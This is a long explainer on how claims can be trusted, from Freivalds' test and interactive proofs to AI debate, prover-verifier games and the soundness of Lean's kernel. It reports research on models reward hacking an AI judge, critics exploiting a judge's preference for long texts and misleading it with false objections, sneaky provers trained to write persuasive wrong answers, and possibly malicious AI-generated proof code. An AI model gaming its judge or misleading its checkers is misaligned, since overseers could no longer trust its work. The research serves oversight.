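This wrong $C$ passes one round with probability 1/2, and no wrong answer, whatever its size, has a higher chance of passing. To see why, suppose $C$ has an error in column $j$ of some row. If every coin toss is fixed except the one for entry $j$ of $r$, changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ in that row by the size of the error, which isn't zero. So the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values, and at least half of the possible choices of $r$ expose the mistake.

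Each new round uses new tosses, so the chance that a wrong answer passes twenty rounds is at most

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is less than one in a million. A right answer always passes. Even if only one claimed product in a hundred were right, Bayes' rule would give one that passed twenty rounds a better than 99.99% chance of being right. Independence, which is so hard to establish for several proof checkers or several doctors, comes from the coin tosses here. The tosses must stay secret until $C$ is fixed, because someone who knew them in advance could design a wrong $C$ that passes.

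For two-by-two matrices, the test saves no work. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes about three million, and all twenty rounds take about 60 million. Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) describes a version that needs only one round. It draws a single random number $r$ from a large enough range and uses the column 1, $r$, $r^2$ and so on.

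### Questioning an untrusted prover

A checker can check more claims by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power but may also be lying. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim (completeness), and no prover can have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one (soundness).

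A well-known example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabeling the dots of one turns it into the other. The relabeling is itself a certificate that they are isomorphic. It is much less obvious how to certify that two graphs are not isomorphic, because twenty dots can be relabeled in more than two quintillion ways and none of them may work. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a prover to convince a verifier:

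1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it was.
4. They repeat this with new tosses and shuffles, and the verifier accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A lying prover therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and twenty rounds with probability below one in a million, as in Freivalds' test. People could use the same method to test a friend who claims to taste the difference between two wines, by pouring glasses out of sight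 and asking which is which.

A verifier who follows the rules learns only that the graphs differ, because each right answer repeats a coin toss result the verifier already knew. Thaler also points out that a record of the conversation need not convince anyone else, since they would have to trust that the prover did not know the questions in advance. The Riemann code is more useful here because anyone can run a checker on it.

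### What IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem say

Around 1990, computer scientists proved that interactive proofs can settle exactly the questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These questions form the class PSPACE, and the result is known as IP = PSPACE. "Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and the verifier's working time is limited in the same way. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. A winning strategy has to cover every reply by the opponent, so it may be far too long to write out, but a prover could still convince a verifier that one exists.

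Under the PCP theorem, named for probabilistically checkable proofs, anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it in a longer format that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols needed for a given level of confidence doesn't grow with the length of the proof. Thaler compares this verifier to a lazy referee who reads only a few words of a paper but can be highly confident that the proof is valid. In principle, someone could rewrite the 17-million-line Riemann proof so that a verifier would need to read almost none of it.

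Both theorems require an exact statement of the claim, and as with any formal proof, someone still has to confirm that it is the claim people meant. Both also limit the verifier's work much more than the prover's. According to Thaler, straightforward versions of these methods would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Researchers have since made them much more efficient, and some real systems, notably public blockchains, now use them. In *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* (2019), Aaronson observed that such proofs were either theoretical or used in cryptography, and played no part in mathematical research.

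In the comments under the same post, a reader asked whether mathematicians should accept a random check with a tiny chance of error, given that ordinary published proofs are sometimes wrong. Aaronson replied that in practice the theoretical chance of error would be much smaller than the chance of a bad random number generator. Similarly, the one-in-a-million chance of error for Freivalds' test holds only if the coin flips are fair and the program has no bugs.

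### AI debate

Most questions are not stated in an exact language. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to bring some of the power of interactive proofs to ordinary questions. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. The judge might never find the one bad step in a long argument alone, but the opposing system has a reason to point it out, and the judge then has to examine only that step. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the theoretical result that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE. Real debaters make mistakes and judges have biases, so researchers have had to test how well debate works.

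Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and no opponent replies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, except that in many experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

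Early experiments, up to 2024, had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but debate beat consultancy in later experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrank when the judge could also see the passage, which suggests that part of it came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from better checking.

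Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden passages. They wrote pairs of statements about little-known technology, one true and one false. One pair differed on whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only explored the possibility. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were 507 people across five experiments who had no expertise in the subjects, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

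People who read a debate chose the true statement 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Debate seems to have helped, but probably by less than the full 16 percentage points, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so even random answers would have raised its score.

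Combining judgments helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues counted votes within groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But adding judges does not reduce error the way adding rounds of Freivalds' test does, because a misleading argument can fool every judge. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven made no significant difference.

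The results for individual AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for such differences. In their experiments, one model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge with and without the critic, giving equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs that did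 not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges tended to treat its objections as evidence without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a place where a puzzle solution contradicted an example. Either one is a certificate that the answer is wrong, and it works for the same reason as Alpöge's three points. Further rounds of argument after a single critique added no measurable benefit.

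### Debate in training

Researchers also use debate to train models. When an AI judge's approval is the only reward, a model can learn to win that approval without becoming more accurate, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The judge saw only the solution in one version of the training, and in the other it also saw a critique from a second copy of the model, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

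Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. The model reached 77.3% when trained with the correct answers as the reward. The longer reliability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

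These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. So adding an opponent does not guarantee soundness if either side can exploit the judge's weaknesses.

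### Training models to give checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI developed a prover-verifier game for school mathematics. A large model, the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that a small verifier model accepts, and in the sneaky role it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution to get better at telling them apart, and the game repeats. The aim is a helpful prover whose solutions are legible, meaning a weaker reader can follow and check them. But the verifier is a trained model that can make mistakes, so its approval carries no guarantee like the one in the graph protocol. The method also deliberately trains the prover to write persuasive wrong answers in its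 sneaky role.

Training for legibility can also make a model less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using two models to avoid this. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other learns to translate its solution into a form that is easier to check. In the experiments, the solutions became more legible without a loss of accuracy. The paper leaves careful tests with human readers to future work, so it isn't yet clear how much easier the translations are for people to check.

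Self-proving models come closer to the original idea of an interactive proof. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed them in 2024. Such a model gives an answer and then has to prove it to a verifier whose rules people have fixed in advance and shown to be sound. One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 91 and 35, a model might answer 7 and add this equation:

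$$7 = 2 \times 91 - 5 \times 35$$

The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 7 divides both 91 and 35. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, which is 7, so no common divisor can be larger. The guarantee applies to this particular answer, whereas a model's average accuracy measures only how often its answers are right. A poorly trained model may fail to prove some of its correct answers, which makes it less useful, but the verifier still has at most a small probability of accepting a wrong answer.

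### Predictions without certificates

Self-proving models work only for tasks where people can write such a verifier. Ding and colleagues find that AI research systems' claims are easiest to audit when an automatic check decides which results count. They rank formal proof as the strongest check, followed by running a program on tests and by physical experiments, and they place an AI system's own opinion near the bottom. In ChemCrow, a chemistry system from 2023, the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

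Some predictions come with a calculation that others can check. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse can show how it follows from the known motions of the Earth and Moon. A sepsis score, by contrast, is based on patterns in earlier patients' records, and no known law leads from those patterns to what will happen to this patient. Using the methods Thaler describes, a hospital could in principle get a proof that the software ran the agreed model on the right patient's data. That would rule out a computing error or a secretly altered model, but a correctly computed score can still be a wrong prediction. Nobody can prove today that the patient will develop sepsis tomorrow, so a doctor deciding how far to trust the score has to ask how well the model has done with other patients.

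## Why trust the program that checks a proof?

A formal proof, unlike a sepsis score, contains everything needed to check it. But the checker is a program, and programs have bugs. A proof assistant is large software, with an editor, a library and automation that fills in routine steps. Its designers let only one small part, the kernel, decide whether a proof is valid, so that bugs in the other parts cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

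### A checker with one rule

A toy checker accepts proofs written as numbered lists of statements. Each line must either be a permitted assumption or follow from two earlier lines by the checker's only rule, which infers B from A and "A implies B". For example, if earlier lines state "n is divisible by 4" and "n is divisible by 4 implies n is even", a later line can state "n is even".

| Line | Sound proof | Faulty proof |
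|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (assumption) | B (assumption) |
| 2 | A implies B (assumption) | A implies B (assumption) |
| 3 | B (from lines 1 and 2) | A (from lines 1 and 2) |
| Verdict | Accepted | Rejected |

The program checks line 3 only by comparing symbols. Line 2 must consist of line 1, the word "implies" and line 3, in that order. In the faulty proof, line 2 would have to read "B implies A". It doesn't, so the program rejects the proof. This is the correct result, because 6 is even but not divisible by 4, and the program reaches it without using any facts about numbers.

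Lean's kernel applies a version of the same rule. In Lean's logic, which is a type theory, every expression has a type, and a proof of a statement is an expression whose type is that statement. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, sets out the rules of this logic, and one of them reads, in simplified form:

$$\frac{f : A \to B \qquad a : A}{f\,a : B}$$

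If $f$ is a proof of "A implies B" and $a$ is a proof of A, then applying $f$ to $a$ gives a proof of B. Someone who has only a proof $b$ of B can still write $f\,b$, but the kernel rejects it because $f$ takes only proofs of A. Carneiro's version of the core logic has 13 rules, one of which allows extensions such as new data types.

### Proofs from untrusted authors

The toy checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the three lines, just as checking the factors of 8,633 doesn't depend on who found them. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error in the system that finds a proof can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass. This is why an opaque AI system can write a trustworthy proof.

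A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who started the early proof-checking system Automath in the late 1960s. Another design goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) explains that Milner's programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store the proof. HOL Light follows this design. Its kernel has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, so a person can check it by hand. Lean stores its proofs, which takes more memory but lets other programs recheck them.

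An untrusted author can still interfere with the check, because building a Lean project can run any code the author included. That code could tamper with the kernel or change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. Lean's current reference manual therefore treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Comparator builds the project in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the proof as plain data. It then runs one or more checkers on that data where the author's code can't interfere, and confirms that the proof's statement matches one the reader supplied.

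### What is left to trust

Even a reader who takes these precautions relies on several things:

| What the reader relies on | What could go wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms | An author adds a false one | A list of the axioms behind each theorem |
| The logic | Its rules lead to a contradiction even when a program follows them correctly | A proof that it is as safe as standard set theory |
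| The kernel's code | A programming mistake skips a necessary check | Other checkers, and proofs about checkers |
| The compiler and supporting software | Correct source code becomes a faulty program | Checkers that use other compilers and libraries |
| The hardware | A fault changes a result | Repeating the check on another machine |

Lean's reference manual adds the sandbox and comparator itself to these, along with the theorem's statement.

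Lean has three standard axioms, and a single command prints every axiom a theorem uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why readers should look at this list. It presents a very short Lean "proof" of a theorem whose real formal proof takes 13 million lines. Lean lets users replace a slow calculation in the kernel with a fast run of compiled code, and the "proof" exploits a text function for which the two gave different results. The kernel was not at fault. Lean adds an axiom whenever a proof takes this shortcut, so the list of axioms showed the trick.

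Bugs in supporting software can also cause errors in the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for August 21, 2026, older versions of the library Lean uses for very large whole numbers had bugs that could lead to wrong results in rare cases. A checker that does its own arithmetic would catch these errors. Hardware is a smaller worry, because a random fault would matter only if it turned a rejection into an acceptance, and a second run on another machine would almost certainly expose it.

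A proof checker can also be wrong because the logic it implements is flawed. Hales recalls that Bertrand Russell's paradox of 1901 set off a crisis in the foundations of mathematics. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to be both a member of itself and not a member. Type theory was one of the repairs. A proof checker based on the earlier rules could have accepted proofs of false statements, however carefully it was programmed.

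### Why Lean cannot certify itself

If Lean's logic is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, then Lean cannot prove its own consistency. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931, which applies to any consistent system whose proofs a program can check and which has enough arithmetic to describe those proofs.

Gödel constructed a statement $G$ that is true exactly if the system has no proof of $G$. If the system did prove $G$, it could also confirm that such a proof exists and conclude that $G$ is false, which would be a contradiction. So a consistent system cannot prove $G$. The system can carry out this argument itself. If $\text{Con}$ is the statement that the system is consistent, it can therefore prove "$\text{Con}$ implies $G$". A proof of $\text{Con}$ would then give a proof of $G$ by the toy checker's rule:

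$$\frac{\text{Con} \to G \qquad \text{Con}}{G}$$

Since a consistent system cannot prove $G$, it cannot prove $\text{Con}$ either. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including the false one that it is consistent. So a proof in Lean of Lean's own consistency would give us no reason to trust Lean.

Mathematicians can still compare one system with another. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro compared Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC stays consistent after the addition of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved a closer match for second-order arithmetic, the part of mathematics that concerns whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They showed that a statement of second-order arithmetic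 has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in the extended set theory. For such statements, a mathematician who already accepts that set theory takes no extra risk by accepting Lean's logic. Part of the evidence for the set theory is that nobody has found a contradiction in it.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and to multiply it by three and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing had found no exception when, on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI, that Lean's kernel accepted.

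Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the error a week later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He reports that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never have a valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can also accept any theorem and its negation. The short proof did not involve the Collatz procedure, which showed that the fault lay in the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's release notes for July 28, 2026, announce a corrected version.

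This was a soundness bug, a mistake that lets a checker accept a false statement. It involved nested inductive types, which are data types such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed certain such definitions, part of the definition was lost before the kernel had checked it. De Moura calls this an implementation bug and says there is no hole in Lean's theory.

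People who write proofs in the usual way were unlikely to trigger the bug, because the software that prepares their input for the kernel catches the error. To trigger it, an author had to bypass that software and send a definition straight to the kernel. Some people proposed removing or restricting the feature that allows this. De Moura replied that an attacker has other ways to bypass the software, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

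### How often kernels fail

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, in its whole release history. The Lean 4 developers added features to the kernel, mostly to make it faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says people found very few such bugs for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026.

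Lean's release notes describe four soundness bugs in the kernel that its developers fixed within a month that summer. The notes for July 22, 2026, report that Patrick Hulin found one with the help of an OpenAI model. Another was the Collatz bug, and the August release fixed the other two. De Moura also lists six fixes for programming mistakes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The AI systems were finding mistakes that people had overlooked, so the number of discoveries in one month doesn't mean the kernel had suddenly become worse.

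Neither de Moura nor the release notes mention any accepted theorem that turned out to depend on one of these bugs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. Better evidence is that con-leche, a later checker with a proof of its own correctness, has rechecked all of Mathlib. A false theorem is therefore very unlikely to have entered the library through a kernel bug. This evidence does not cover the many Lean projects outside Mathlib that nobody has rechecked.

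Paulson thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely because its kernel contains too much. In systems based on set theory or a simpler type theory, the kernel contains only a few basic principles. The developers use those principles to build complicated data types and recursive functions outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. He admits this is tedious. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a formal proof of correctness.

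The Collatz bug supports his argument because it was in the part of the kernel that handles complicated data types. A tool that Breitner built in August also supports the argument. It constructs Lean's data types from five very basic ones and proves that the constructions behave correctly, and it catches both exploits that an OpenAI agent wrote for one of the August bugs.

### Checking with several programs

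Because Lean stores its proofs, anyone can export one and run a different checker on it. Lean's own kernel is written in C++. Chris Bailey wrote the main outside checker, nanoda, in Rust, and Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website, compares these and other checkers, 36 in all by December 2026. One test, "rec-missing-ih", is a bad proof that exploited one of the August bugs, and the site lists each checker's verdict, running time and memory use on it.

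Exporting a proof is not enough if the same kernel then checks it. Lean's developers note that some of the soundness bugs they fixed could affect even an exported proof, unless the reader also used an outside checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. The command does not yet work for libraries of a billion lines or more, which some people in the Lean community are already proposing.

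Paulson doubts that outside checkers add much. He wrote in July that he knew of no case where one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Kumar's false disproof had also passed nanoda. But de Moura reported two days later that nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel. The disproof passed because it also exploited an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda, already fixed in the current one. Nanoda also caught all of the mistakes that Selsam found. People discovered those by searching the kernel for weaknesses, so Paulson's remark may still be literally true, but a reader who had also used nanoda would have been protected from them.

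### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Using several checkers works best if their failures are independent. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 missile-defense programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

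Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$ and the failures are independent, then the chance that at least two programs fail on the same input is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

The products give the chance that no program fails, and the sum gives the chance that exactly one does. With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255.

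Students working separately made mistakes on the same inputs because those inputs were harder to handle correctly, not because the students had copied from one another. Programs failed together on only about one input in 800, so comparing their outputs would still have exposed many errors. But multiplying the individual failure rates would have predicted only a tenth as many joint failures.

Lean's checkers also share a specification, so everyone who implements one faces the same difficult parts. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had carried over the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Checkers written by different people in different programming languages can still accept the same bogus proof. For example, nanoda accepted one that exploited an August bug in the official kernel. If Lean's rules themselves led to a contradiction, every checker that followed them correctly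 would accept a proof of it.

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, but deliberate attacks are a harder test. Someone who finds one bug in each of two checkers may be able to exploit both in a single proof, as Kumar's disproof did. The safety of the combination then depends on how hard the bugs are to find, and AI has made finding them much easier. Kumar believes the disproof's use of a recently reported nanoda bug was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

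### Checkers with a proof of correctness

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, considers the real remedy to be verified checkers, which come with a formal proof that they never accept a false statement. In July he began with a program that would justify each step in set theory as it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then created con-leche, which is written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, and people used con-leche in November to check the Riemann proof.

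The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each statement corresponds to a set, and a proof of the statement to a member of that set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The theorem protects against programming mistakes in the checker and flaws in Lean's logic, as long as the set theory is consistent. Con-leche is still fast. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

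A bug in Lean's compiler could still turn con-leche into a faulty program. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A proof that passes both checkers is safe unless bugs in both compilers let the same error through.

Carneiro has spent years working on a consistency proof for lean4lean. A finished proof would be especially useful because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. The work had already exposed one soundness bug in that kernel, but by August 2026 the proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the Collatz bug when he reached that part. In December Breitner reported rumors that AI had finished the underlying theory, although nobody had published it.

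Breitner checked the proof about con-leche with the official Lean kernel, whose bugs had prompted the project. The circularity is limited, because a programming mistake could make con-leche accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also accepted a faulty proof that con-leche contains no such mistake. Anyone who worries about that can run other checkers on the same proof.

More checking cannot remove every assumption, however. The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Gödel's theorem means that this cannot be proved in Lean, because the proof would also establish Lean's own consistency. Someone also has to read the theorem about con-leche and decide whether it expresses what a trustworthy checker should do.

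## How do people know that the right theorem was proved?

Every formal theorem needs such a reader, because a checker confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, trains students to write formal proofs and blogs about it on Xena. On November 12, 2026, he published four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because someone checked it in Lean:

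1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and the code.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version with a mistake in it. In ordinary notation it reads:

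$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

The symbol $\mathbb{N}$ stands for the natural numbers, which many mathematicians start at 1 but Lean starts at 0. If $a = b = c = 0$ and $n = 3$, then $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because a false statement can be grammatical. Adding the condition that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are greater than 0 fixes the statement.

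This mistake is fairly harmless, since a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof of a false statement. The worst likely outcome is that an AI system disproves the statement and someone who hasn't read the statement closely announces a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may well have a proof. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, a proposed grading system for formal proofs, use this familiar inequality as an example:

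$$\sqrt{ab} \le \frac{a+b}{2} \quad \text{for } a \ge 0 \text{ and } b \ge 0$$

If an AI system writes $a \ge 1$ and $b \ge 1$ instead, Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers any pair with a number below 1. If it writes only $a + b \ge 0$, the theorem also covers pairs such as 10 and −1, whose product has no real square root. Lean's square root function has to return a value for every real number, and it returns 0 for negative ones, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5 and holds only because of this programming convention.

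### Thousands of lines behind one statement

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot mistakes like these in a short statement. But the meaning of a statement depends on the definitions of its terms, which depend on further definitions. Mathlib supplies many of these definitions, which experts have reviewed. If Mathlib lacks a term, someone has to define it before anyone can state the theorem.

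Even stating a theorem formally can take a lot of work. Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, none of which prove the conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Groups describe symmetry, and according to the theorem, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

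He thinks Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The theorem says that the list of groups is complete. If the code had defined one sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it.

This reasoning catches only mistakes that leave a group out. If a definition were too broad, the list would include groups that don't belong on it, and the theorem would be easier to prove. If one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the proof would be trivial. Someone has to read the definitions to rule out this kind of mistake.

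Authors can make this reading much shorter. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a project that used AI to formalize 20 papers in economics and computer science, producing a repository of 986,391 lines. For each paper, the AI collects the definitions and theorem statements, without proofs, in one compact file. A person compares that file with the paper, and Lean checks everything else. Garg writes that formalization errors are most common in translating the statements into Lean.

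AI models can help with the comparison, but they make mistakes too. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened versions. GPT-6 Sol approved no wrong statements in the test, but it recognized only 52.4% of the right ones. GPT-6 Sol's kind of error is much better for someone deciding what to believe, because it creates extra human work but doesn't let a wrong statement through.

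### What OpenAI's code proved

Many of the mismatches in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 were obvious. According to Buzzard, about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with some Lean code. He also found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not state, let alone prove, the paper's main theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377 results. The totals differ because they count papers, theorems with code and results, and one result may take up several papers.

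OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were incomplete. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof would think Lean had checked the conjecture.

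The three retracted papers had no Lean code, and they were retracted because of a sign error. A formal proof would have caught such an error. But three retractions are too few to show how much safer the papers with code are.

A label such as "proved" can also mean less than it seems to. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on Prove2Me, an online platform for formal proofs. All ten sought faster ways to multiply very large whole numbers. The platform marked five as proved. Three of these proved the full claim, and the other two proved it only for particular constants. In a related session, the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but none was a step in the proof of the target theorem.

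### Does the code compile?

When someone compiles a Lean project, Lean sends every proof in it to the kernel. This is routine for projects of ordinary size but not for the largest AI-generated ones.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile there as Mathlib does. He had to use a computer supplied by the company whose work he was checking, but the code is public, so anyone with a large enough machine can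 repeat the test.

The formal proof follows a 1995 account of the argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Its main argument works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17. An earlier formal proof by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes, so there is no gap. Someone told only that the code compiled could not have known whether it proved the theorem for every exponent. Buzzard also ran comparator on the proof, and it passed.

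He says mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from this formalization, because he was already 99.9% sure of it. He is much more interested in what it shows about AI. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it can also examine recent research that relies on results supposedly "known to the experts" and find incomplete arguments.

A successful build is not enough, however, because Lean code compiles without an error even when it contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof (*SorryDB*, 2026). Mathematicians use the placeholder to sketch an argument before they fill in the details.

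### Placeholders and added axioms

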